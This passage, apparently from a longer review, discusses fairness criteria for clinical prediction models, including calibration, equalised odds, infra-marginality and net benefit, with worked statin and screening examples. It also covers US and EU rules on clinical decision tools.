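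The disagreement is about whether fairness depends on the facts about patients or on the evidence a doctor has. If it depends on the facts, two equally ill patients with unequal chances of diagnosis are treated unequally, even when no one could have told them apart from healthy patients. If it depends on the evidence, a doctor who responds the same way to the same evidence has treated everyone fairly. The second view is a more plausible standard for blaming the doctor, but the first better explains why patients whose illness was missed have reason to want different evidence.

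### Unequal errors as a warning

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a version of ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates. She imagines a disease test given to 100 people from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive test | 20 | 5 |
| Ill, negative test | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative test | 14 | 57 |

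A positive result is right about three-quarters of the time in both groups, so the test meets predictive parity. But it finds 91 per cent of ill Greens and only 42 per cent of ill Blues, and it gives false alarms to 59 per cent of healthy Greens and 8 per cent of healthy Blues.

Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what a doctor should believe, whereas fairness mostly concerns what to do. The right action also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a paediatrician recommends rabies shots for a baby after the mother finds a bat in her house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal.

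Hellman prefers the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which can indicate how a rule weighs the two mistakes. The ratio is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. If a court convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence than it required for white defendants, the ratio would differ between the two groups, and the court would clearly be unfair. But Hellman acknowledges that the ratio can also differ when the court applies the same standard to everyone, because the groups have different base rates. She therefore treats a difference as a reason for suspicion and not as unfairness in itself. It should prompt people to check whether the data are biased, and whether the algorithm is "compounding injustice" by using the effects of past mistreatment to justify treating people badly again.

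This claim is modest and reasonable, but it applies only partly to medicine. A high-risk score can keep a defendant in jail, whereas it often gets a patient extra care. If poverty has caused more diabetes in one group, a model that flags more people in that group for treatment may help repair the injustice. Hellman's worry applies better to the algorithm that predicted costs, because it treated low spending on Black patients as a sign that they needed less care.

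Her measure also fails to detect some gaps. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the false positive rate was equal to the false negative rate in group C, and the same was true in group D. The ratio is therefore 1 in both groups, even though the model misses three times as many ill patients in group D.

Hellman doubts that lower accuracy for one group is unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, mostly because it gives undeserved high marks to badly prepared men. It is hard to say that this exam treats men unfairly compared with women. Her argument is weaker for clinical models because patients, unlike these students, seldom benefit from errors, whether false positives or false negatives, so lower accuracy nearly always leaves the group with more harm.

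### Is calibration necessary?

Some philosophers think Hedden should have rejected calibration too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* notes that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some uses of a prediction but not others.

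Calibration can also conflict with the idea that fairness requires a model to ignore a person's group. Hedden imagines people in two rooms holding unlabelled coins, which each have a 10 per cent chance of landing heads in one room and a 30 per cent chance in the other. Predictions can be calibrated only if they take the room into account. Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore the group rather than give up calibration. In medicine, that seems right when a patient's group carries real information missing from the rest of the record.

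Weakening calibration does not easily end the conflict with equal error rates. Base rate tracking requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that even this is incompatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. If ill patients average y and healthy patients average x in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by (y − x) times the difference in base rates. When base rates differ, base rate tracking therefore requires y − x to be 1, which means perfect prediction. However, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found another condition weaker than calibration that is compatible with equalised odds.

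### Fairness in decisions and outcomes

A prediction affects a patient only when someone acts on it, so several writers look for fairness in the decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit and harm. That justification varies, so no single statistical criterion follows from the principle in every case. If having a disease entitles a patient to treatment, equally ill patients should have equal chances of getting it, which supports equalised odds. If the entitlement depends on estimated risk, as it does for many preventive drugs, the principle supports treating patients with the same risk alike.

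Others go further and judge a decision by its consequences. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Patty and Penn (2023) find that statistical notions of fairness are disconnected from those based on welfare. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a college admissions example in which several popular fairness criteria would produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise admit. One criterion would force the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

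Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of cancers in each of two groups. All the flagged patients in one group can get to a follow-up appointment, but only half in the other can. Then 80 per cent of patients with cancer reach a specialist in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, even though the model performs equally well for both. Hedden advises intervening where the problem is. Paying for transport would probably help these patients more than altering the model.

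On this view, equal performance matters, when it does, because errors affect people's health. But a hospital has to decide whether to use the model before it knows the effect on health, so error rates are useful evidence even for someone who cares only about outcomes.

### What "ought implies can" excuses

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no model can satisfy every fairness criterion, so nobody can have a duty to build one that does. According to Hedden, one can respond to this impossibility by saying either that every model is unavoidably unfair in some respect or that some of the criteria were never requirements of fairness. "Ought implies can" does not show which criteria to give up, or that giving them up does no harm.

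Even when equal performance is impossible, developers still have a duty to choose well. Someone who can't keep both of two promises still has to decide which matters more, and owes an explanation to the person they let down. Hoche and colleagues ask developers to decide which definition of fairness suits the clinical task, which disparities to correct and what the correction is meant to achieve. They also want developers to document even the gaps that are nobody's fault, so that clinicians know about them.

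The principle is much less useful against a demand for equality on a single measure. A developer can always meet equalised odds by making some flags random, so the reason to reject that demand has to be that too much disease would be missed. This is an argument from the harm of levelling down, and its strength depends on how large that harm is.

What people can do also depends on their role and how much time they have. A developer working from last year's records cannot supply a measurement that nobody took, but a health service can pay to have it taken next year. Just as a borrower who gambles away the money still owes the debt, an institution that never collected data on some of its patients cannot use the lack of data to show that it owed them nothing better.

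## Which criterion suits which clinical decision?

A hospital that cannot satisfy every fairness criterion still has to choose among them, and the choice affects which patients get treated. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks, and its benefits outweigh its side effects for anyone with a ten-year risk above 10 per cent. A perfectly calibrated model sorts patients into risks of 5, 15 and 40 per cent. Groups L and H each have 1,000 patients, but more of those in group H are at high risk:

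| Risk | Group L: patients | Group L: heart attacks if untreated | Group H: patients | Group H: heart attacks if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 300 | 15 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 300 | 45 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 1,000 | 220 |

Doctors who treat everyone above 10 per cent risk treat 300 patients in group L and 700 in group H. They reach 70 of the 105 people in group L who would have a heart attack and 205 of the 220 in group H, so sensitivity is 67 per cent in group L and 93 per cent in group H. The false positive rates are 26 and 63 per cent. The model is very unfair by the standard of equalised odds.

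Raising group H's threshold to 20 per cent lowers its sensitivity to 73 per cent and its false positive rate to 31 per cent, close to group L's rates. But the 300 people in group H with a 15 per cent risk now go without the drug, while the 200 people in group L with the same risk still get it. If untreated, 45 of those 300 people will have a heart attack, and the change benefits nobody in group L.

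Raising group L's sensitivity to 93 per cent instead would mean treating about 560 of the 700 people in the group whose risk is only 5 per cent. On average, the drug does people at this risk more harm than good.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

The model ranks patients about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.73 in group L and 0.74 in group H. The error rates differ because the groups have different proportions of patients at each of the three risk levels. In group L, so many people have a 5 per cent risk that they account for a third of the group's heart attacks, and a threshold of 10 per cent misses all of these. In group H, people at that risk level account for only 7 per cent of heart attacks.

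*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this problem infra-marginality. Patients at the margin have a risk close to the threshold, and decisions about them show what standard the doctors are applying. An error rate is an average over everyone, including patients far from the margin, so it can differ between groups that face exactly the same standard. Different base rates are the usual cause, but groups C and D had the same base rate, and their error rates still differed because the measurements separated patients into more extreme risks in group C.

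*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. Scores can be calibrated without being that accurate. A bank that wanted to refuse loans to a minority could score applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. Its scores might be calibrated, but it would turn away reliable borrowers who lived in neighbourhoods with high average risk.

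The same thing could happen in group L by accident. If a clinic did not run the test that separates the 5 per cent patients from the 15 per cent patients, the model would give all 900 of them a score of 7.2 per cent. That score is calibrated, because 65 of the 900 will have a heart attack. But it is below the threshold, so the 200 people whose risk is 15 per cent would go untreated.

### Statins and a guideline's threshold

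Under American guidelines from 2019, doctors should consider a statin, which lowers cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes is above 7.5 per cent, and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20 per cent. Foryciarz and colleagues (2022) examined how adjusting the risk model towards equalised odds affects this advice. They used the records of 25,619 people from six long-running American studies and divided the people into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black.

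The team trained an ordinary model, recalibrated it separately for each group, and trained another version with a penalty for unequal error rates at the two thresholds. For each version, they estimated the real risk of people whose score was exactly at a threshold:

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated for each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
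| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

Doctors who followed the guideline with the penalised model would start to consider statins at a real risk of about 4 per cent, but would not class a patient as high-risk until the real risk was above 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because the test set had only about 2,560 people, but even the lower end of its confidence interval is 33 per cent. AUROC hardly changed (0.827 for the ordinary model and 0.822 for the penalised one), so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the change in calibration. The penalty reduced the differences in false positive rates across the four groups but did not remove them. At the lower threshold, the standard deviation of these rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 points.

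Recalibrating for each group had the opposite effect at the lower threshold. It brought the scores closer to real risks, but the standard deviation of the false negative rates rose from 2.0 to 3.8 points. It also made some scores less accurate. Among Black men, a score of 20 per cent corresponded to a real risk of about 17 per cent before recalibration and about 27 per cent afterwards, probably because few people in the recalibration data had such high scores. Foryciarz and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration in each group near the thresholds that doctors use, and recalibrating only if necessary.

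The American Heart Association has since introduced equations called PREVENT, which leave out race. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, Black adults lose eligibility for statins and blood pressure drugs under PREVENT at higher rates than white adults, and men are twice as likely to be affected as women. The article rightly concludes that removing race from an equation does not remove racial disparities, but the loss of eligibility alone does not show whether the change is unfair. Many of these people may have been taking drugs they did not need if the older equations overestimated their risk, but they will miss treatment they need if PREVENT underestimates it. Finding out which is the case requires comparing predicted risk with actual risk near the treatment thresholds.

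### Why one threshold can be best for every group

Net benefit gives a reason to use the same threshold for everyone. For a threshold t and N patients,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The weight comes from the choice of threshold. Let b be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack, and h the harm of treating someone who would not. Treating a patient with risk r then does r × b − (1 − r) × h of good on average. This is zero at the threshold, so h/b must equal t/(1 − t). If we measure everything in units of b, treating a patient with risk r adds

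r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive above the threshold and negative below it, whichever group the patient belongs to. If the scores are calibrated in every group, treating everyone above t therefore gives each group the most net benefit that the scores allow. With a threshold of 10 per cent, treating a patient at 15 per cent risk adds 0.056, and treating one at 5 per cent subtracts the same amount. For groups L and H, this gives:

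| Rule | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, group L | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, group H |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone above 10% | 44 | 150 |
| Raise group H's threshold to 20% | 44 | 133 |
| Raise group L's sensitivity to 93% | 14 | 150 |

In 2022, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues made this argument and tested it on statins in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They used American insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 and assumed that a statin cuts anyone's risk by 27.5 per cent. They compared ordinary training on everyone's data with separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and training aimed at the worst-served group.

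No method consistently gave every group more net benefit than ordinary training. Some methods brought small gains, but these came from better calibration. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds for each model's miscalibration, no method did better than ordinary training for any group.

Large penalties for unequal error rates made those rates more similar across groups, but net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, so adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it. After that adjustment, error rates differed between groups about as much as under ordinary training, or more, so much of the earlier equality had come from scores that no longer matched real risks. Small penalties did little harm and slightly improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk in every group.

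### When the argument fails

This assumes that the recorded outcomes are right. The algorithm that predicted costs was close to calibrated for costs, but a single threshold on its scores still excluded Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

The benefit of treatment also has to rise with risk. It often does for preventive drugs, because a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks prevents more of them in people at higher risk. But the patients most likely to die after an operation may be the ones it helps least, in which case high risk is a poor reason to operate.

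Another assumption is that the treatment works equally well in each group and that patients weigh its benefits and harms in the same way. If the drug did half as much good in group H, the right threshold there would be about 18 per cent, and people at 15 per cent should be left untreated. A separate threshold can therefore be justified by differences in the treatment's effects or in patients' wishes, but not by unequal error rates alone.

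An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision if it reflects disadvantages that someone could remedy. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, describe an algorithm from 2007 that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It gave lower estimates to African American and Hispanic women, which steered them towards further surgery. The difference probably reflected income, education and insurance. The developers removed race and ethnicity from the algorithm in 2021. Even if the original estimates were calibrated, better support during labour might have helped these women more than another caesarean.

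Finally, calibration does not show how much a model could be improved. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated model may predict poorly for some groups, as in the example of the missing test in group L. Even with the best threshold, a poor score can leave many patients untreated who would have been treated if the score were better.

### When places are scarce

Hospitals often cannot treat everyone above the ideal threshold. If a hospital had enough of the drug for only 500 of the 2,000 patients, treating the 500 with a 40 per cent risk would give the greatest total net benefit. Patients with a 15 per cent risk would not get the drug, which would reduce net benefit by 11 per 1,000 patients in group L and 17 per 1,000 in group H. Calibration does not show whether that division is fair.

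Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, developed a measure for such cases. Ordinary net benefit is zero in every group if nobody is treated, even though that policy does more harm where the disease is more common. Their subgroup net benefit includes the health of the group before treatment:

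subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit,

where p is the group's base rate and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes. With no treatment, group L scores 0.895 and group H 0.780. If the drug prevents half of heart attacks and there is enough for everyone, treating all patients above 10 per cent raises these figures to 0.917 and 0.855, and the gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 6.2. Raising group H's threshold to bring the error rates together would leave a gap of 7.1 points. So in this example, making the error rates more equal makes the difference in health larger.

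Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using models that select people for a diabetes prevention programme at a five-year risk threshold of 15 per cent. Without the programme, subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people, the worst-off group. A model that included ethnicity narrowed this gap by 48. It raised the figure for Asian people by 55, whereas a model without ethnicity, which underestimated their risk, raised it by about 23. Selecting a random 5 per cent of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but made both groups worse off.

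For lung cancer screening, the researchers assumed that only 3 per cent of people could have a scan, although the model would have selected 4.8 per cent at the usual threshold of 1.5 per cent. They then tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the combinations where the most deprived fifth could benefit more only if total benefit fell, total benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, but benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A health service could therefore favour deprived patients with very little loss of total benefit, though whether it should depends on its priorities.

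Where staff use scores mainly to decide whom to help first, how the scores rank patients matters more than any threshold. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, trained a model on hospital records of 1.3 million people in Ontario. It predicts who will have to stay in hospital after they no longer need acute care, so that staff can arrange support early. They therefore judged fairness without a threshold. One of their measures was the cross-group AUROC, the probability that a patient from one group whose discharge is delayed ranks above a patient from the other group whose discharge is not.

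Comparing patients across groups makes sense because they compete for the same help, but this measure also depends on the spread of risk. In the heart attack example, 90 per cent of the time a person in group H who will have a heart attack ranks above a person in group L who will not. When the person who will have the heart attack is in group L and the one who will not is in group H, the figure is only 53 per cent, even though every score is exactly right. Calibration within groups is a better requirement for a queue, because it ensures that patients with the same score have the same average risk, whichever group they come from.

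### Screening and image reading

In screening, a missed case usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to compare sensitivity between groups. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared false negative rates between racial and ethnic groups at a risk threshold of 5 per cent, which about three-quarters of patients exceeded. Using this threshold implies that missing a recurrence is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check, so net benefit at this threshold also weights missed cases heavily.

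Calibration can also help find missed cases. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that if a diabetes screening model ignored race and ethnicity, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would go unscreened although they could expect to benefit, and about 9 per cent of white patients would be screened although they could expect screening to leave them worse off.

Many models that read medical images give doctors only a result, such as "no finding". Doctors then have no risk score to compare against a guideline, so calibration is of little use to them, and sensitivity and specificity are the natural measures. The disease is also either present or absent when the scan is taken, so each result is either right or wrong.

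Differences in case mix, such as later diagnosis in one group, can still mislead an auditor here. Comparing patients with tumours of similar size would better indicate whether the model reads both groups' images equally well.

### An appraisal of 63 metrics

Equal sensitivity and equalised odds are the most common fairness criteria in clinical prediction, according to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, which describes the choice between criteria as a matter of policy. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, think the common choice is a mistake. They found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 of these were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. These are some of their verdicts:

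| Metric | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC parity | Recommended | Only alongside a measure of calibration |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Needs a clear clinical rationale, and more testing |
| Demographic parity among patients alike in a legitimate factor, such as other illnesses | Recommended | The factor should not interact with the protected characteristic |
| Calibration measures | Use with caution | Need a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
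| Equal sensitivity, equal false positive rates | Use with caution | Report both, since the threshold is often arbitrary |
| Sensitivity in the worst-served group | Use with caution | Can lead to levelling down, and one small group can distort it |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two error rates, and incompatible with predictive parity when base rates differ |
| Equal overall accuracy | Inadvisable | Treats all errors alike, and a flawed model can score higher than a sound one |

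Matos and colleagues' verdict on equalised odds is less severe than it looks, because they allow researchers to report its two halves separately. They mainly object to combining them into one number. An "equalised odds difference" of 10 points could mean more missed cancers in one group or more false alarms, and doctors need to know which. The objection about incompatibility is weaker, since it applies equally to predictive parity, which they would allow with caution.

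Infra-marginality is a better reason to reject equalised odds as a target, but it also affects AUROC, a metric Matos and colleagues recommend. Even with the best possible model, AUROC was 0.90 in group C and 0.70 in group D. AUROC parity is therefore useful for describing a model but unsuitable as a requirement. Matos and colleagues seem to accept something like this, because they would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group than insist on parity. They based their verdicts on expert judgement and did not test the metrics on data, so some of the verdicts may change.

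There is also a good argument for comparing error rates. Chakradeo and colleagues present them alongside calibration because missed cases and false alarms have different consequences. They advise readers to look for an explanation of a study's choice of metric.

Error rates can also reveal a fault that calibration does not. When group L's clinic did not carry out the test, the scores stayed calibrated, but sensitivity fell from 67 to 38 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in group H. That gap would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but it alone would not show whether the clinic lacked a useful test or the group had many low-risk patients. This fits Hellman's view that unequal error rates are a reason for suspicion but are not unfair in themselves.

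*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) used error rates in a similar way. The researchers tested lung cancer models for equalised odds and found that sensitivity differed significantly between hospitals. They then took the model with the largest difference and examined its calibration at each hospital.

### A model with acceptable calibration and unequal errors

JoRisk, a model from 2026, shows how hard an unequal result can be to interpret. Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, developed it from Jordan's national health records to predict cardiovascular disease within about five years. They found its calibration acceptable in both sexes, but its other results differed:

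| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 49% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.76 |

About half of the men who did not develop the disease were flagged, compared with a fifth of the women who did not. Moshawih and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest recalibration or separate thresholds for men and women.

Some of the difference is probably due to infra-marginality. Men in Jordan's records had more cardiovascular disease than women, so a single threshold will flag more of them, whether or not they go on to develop it. But the model also ranks men less well. Men's risks may be more alike, or the records may lack something that matters more for men. They did not include smoking, for example. A separate threshold for men would not help with either problem, but recording smoking might help with the second.

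The researchers trained JoRisk and tested its calibration on a sample in which half the patients developed the disease. Among patients with complete laboratory records, only about 5 per cent did. If the rate is the same among the patients doctors will use it on, a score of 48 per cent, roughly JoRisk's threshold, would correspond to a real risk of about 5 per cent. The scores would have to be recalibrated before a doctor could read them as actual risks.

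Raising the threshold for men would bring the error rates for men and women closer together, but if the scores are calibrated, some men would go untreated at risk levels at which women are treated. It is also unclear whether the present threshold is right for either sex, because the researchers chose it to maximise a combination of statistical measures that don't account for how much good or harm a treatment would do.

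## May a hospital use a tool that works less well for some patients?

A hospital generally may use such a tool. Neither American nor European law requires a clinical tool to work equally well for every patient group, although under both, someone is expected to look for gaps in performance and act on them. Whether a hospital should use the tool depends mainly on how good its patients' care would be without it.

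### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, from printed risk charts to neural networks. Nearly every hospital takes federal money, so the rule binds nearly all of them. As La Cava and colleagues point out, it holds hospitals responsible even for tools that another company developed.

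A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of them. The ban took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two duties. According to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, the provision is not meant to discourage the use of such tools. The American Hospital Association had urged HHS, when it proposed the rule, not to deter hospitals from using beneficial algorithms.

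If HHS finds that a hospital has discriminated, it can order the hospital to remedy the effects and can ultimately withdraw the hospital's federal funds. Courts have also allowed patients to sue under section 1557, though La Cava and colleagues are unsure how common or effective such suits will be.

### Which gaps count as discrimination?

The rule leaves this open, which is La Cava and colleagues' main complaint. A missed cancer deprives a patient of treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, so either error might count as denying someone a benefit. When base rates differ between groups, a hospital cannot equalise the two error rates and the positive predictive value all at once. Developers may therefore fear that any design would break the rule. La Cava and colleagues want regulators to specify which errors matter. In the meantime, they advise developers and hospitals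 to decide what benefit a tool should bring and choose the fairness criterion accordingly.

The fear seems exaggerated for the duty to reduce risk, which requires reasonable efforts, not equal results. A hospital that had worked out which error did more harm, compared the available tools and recorded its reasons would have a good defence. But the general ban has no exception for reasonable efforts and sets no numerical limit. Some researchers borrow the "four-fifths rule" from employment law, which treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80 per cent of another group's. Matos and colleagues warn that satisfying this rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the legal standard.

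La Cava and colleagues also object that the duty to identify tools covers those that use protected characteristics as inputs, but many of the best-known biased tools did not use them. The algorithm that predicted costs did not use patients' race, and the chest X-ray models that missed more disease in some groups used only the image. The rule may also encourage hospitals to prefer tools that leave out these characteristics, since such tools need less review, even when they are less accurate or less fair.

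This objection holds for the X-ray models but is weaker for the cost algorithm, which did use age and sex. Most clinical risk scores use one or both, so a hospital that follows the rule literally will end up with a long list of tools to check. It may then check each tool only for the characteristic that put it on the list, and never look at race. La Cava and colleagues would instead start with tools that predict outcomes known to differ between groups, whatever inputs those tools use.

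HHS estimated that an organisation could review all its tools for discrimination in one hour. La Cava and colleagues note that experts took ten months to review the equation for kidney function, which has only a few inputs. La Cava and colleagues propose a standard guide to how often and how thoroughly hospitals should audit their tools, written for small rural hospitals as well as large ones. Hospitals that followed it would have some legal protection.

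### What changed in 2026

The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, confirms that the other provisions remain in effect.

Another change may matter more. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers race, colour and national origin. In American law, disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group disproportionately, while disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. La Cava and colleagues had expected most lawsuits over clinical tools to allege disparate impact,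 because few hospitals intend to miss more disease in one group. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

The section 1557 regulations require hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations. HHS has removed the Title VI provisions on disparate impact, so a complaint about unintended racial effects has lost part of its legal basis. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary for providers of care to older people, stresses that the change does not affect the separate regulations on sex, age and disability. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that section 1557 itself follows a disparate-impact model. Courts may have to decide whether section 1557's general ban on discrimination still covers unintended racial effects.

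The July rule also deleted a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. HHS argued that the old regulations had encouraged "racial balancing". The deletion could make some remedies legally risky. La Cava and colleagues argue that reducing a disparity sometimes requires a tool to take race into account, for example through separate thresholds, but a hospital that did so would be intentionally treating patients differently by race. The department still enforces section 1557 against intentional differences in treatment by race. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations in Duke University's medical school admissions, a case that did not involve clinical tools.

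La Cava and colleagues expected the 2024 rule to last because HHS would have to give notice and invite public comment before changing it. As LeadingAge reports, the department changed its Title VI regulations without doing either, so the notice-and-comment requirement may protect the 2024 rule less than they expected.

### What developers have to disclose

Many hospitals get predictive tools as part of their electronic record systems and depend on the developer for information about them. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes the federal requirements in force in January 2026. Developers of certified systems had to supply an "AI model card" with detailed information about each predictive tool they included, including how they had tried to make the tool fair and what their fairness tests had found.

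ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed abolishing the model card in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's reasons were that the card had not been shown to be clinically useful and that White House policy is to deregulate AI. The office has since issued its final rule, which ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes as removing and revising requirements to reduce developers' costs. A hospital can hardly reduce the risk of discrimination from a tool without knowing how the tool performs in each group, so it would be wise to demand those results in the contract, even though it is fair to doubt that busy doctors read model cards.

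The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts more of the burden on developers. It classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval by an outside body. The developer must then use data that are sufficiently representative of the device's intended patients, check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and, where appropriate, state in the instructions how the device performs for specific groups. Hospitals must monitor the device in use and report problems. None of these duties requires equal performance. They do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest.

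### What professional guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, asks researchers to report performance with confidence intervals for key groups of patients. It also asks them to describe known health inequalities, explain anything they did to make the model fairer, and say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way in every group. The last item would help readers spot label bias.

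STANDING Together, a set of health data recommendations from the same year, covers who is in a dataset and who is missing. It recommends that developers identify in advance the groups for whom a tool might work badly, test it in those groups and report the results.

Only FUTURE-AI, an international guideline from 2025, comes close to requiring equal performance. Its fairness principle is that a tool should perform equally well for all groups. But it says perfect fairness may be impossible, and asks developers to find, report and minimise biases so that performance is at least very similar across groups. It does not specify how similar performance must be, or on which measure.

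As Matos and colleagues observe, all three guidelines are cautious and not very specific about fairness. That is reasonable for TRIPOD+AI, because a reporting checklist should apply to every kind of model. A hospital that follows the guidelines will know how much a tool's performance differs between patient groups, but it still has to decide whether to use the tool.

### Comparing the tool with existing care

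Suppose doctors at a skin clinic find 70 of every 100 cancers in group J and 60 of every 100 in group K. These figures are close to what dermatologists achieved from photographs of light and dark skin in the study by Daneshjou and colleagues. A new tool would find 90 in group J. In group K it might find 68, or it might find only 50. For simplicity, assume that the tool replaces the doctors' judgement and raises as many false alarms as they do:

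| Policy | Cancers found per 100, group J | Cancers found per 100, group K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Tool for everyone, if it finds 68 in group K | 90 | 68 | 22 |
| Tool for everyone, if it finds 50 in group K | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Tool for group J only | 90 | 60 | 30 |

If the tool finds 68 cancers in group K, it more than doubles the gap between the groups, but both are better off. Withholding it would mean missing 20 more cancers per 100 in group J and 8 more in group K, which is hard to justify to either group. If the tool finds only 50 in group K, using it for everyone harms that group, so the clinic needs another plan.

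To tell which of these situations it is in, a hospital has to know how well its doctors do in each group without the tool, not just the size of the gap between the groups. Few hospitals measure this, but published figures can help. Before retraining, the skin cancer model DeepDerm found slightly fewer cancers on light skin than dermatologists did in the same images, and less than half as many as they did on dark skin, so replacing the dermatologists with that model would have been a mistake for both groups.

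Much also depends on how doctors use the tool. Suppose it finds only 50 of the 100 cancers in group K, but 15 of those are among the 40 that doctors miss. If doctors use it only to add flags to their own, never to remove them, they will find 75 cancers but also raise more false alarms. If they trust its negative results over their own suspicions, they will find fewer than the 60 they find without it. A hospital could therefore sometimes solve the problem by changing its instructions to doctors instead of the model.

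### Telling clinicians about the gap

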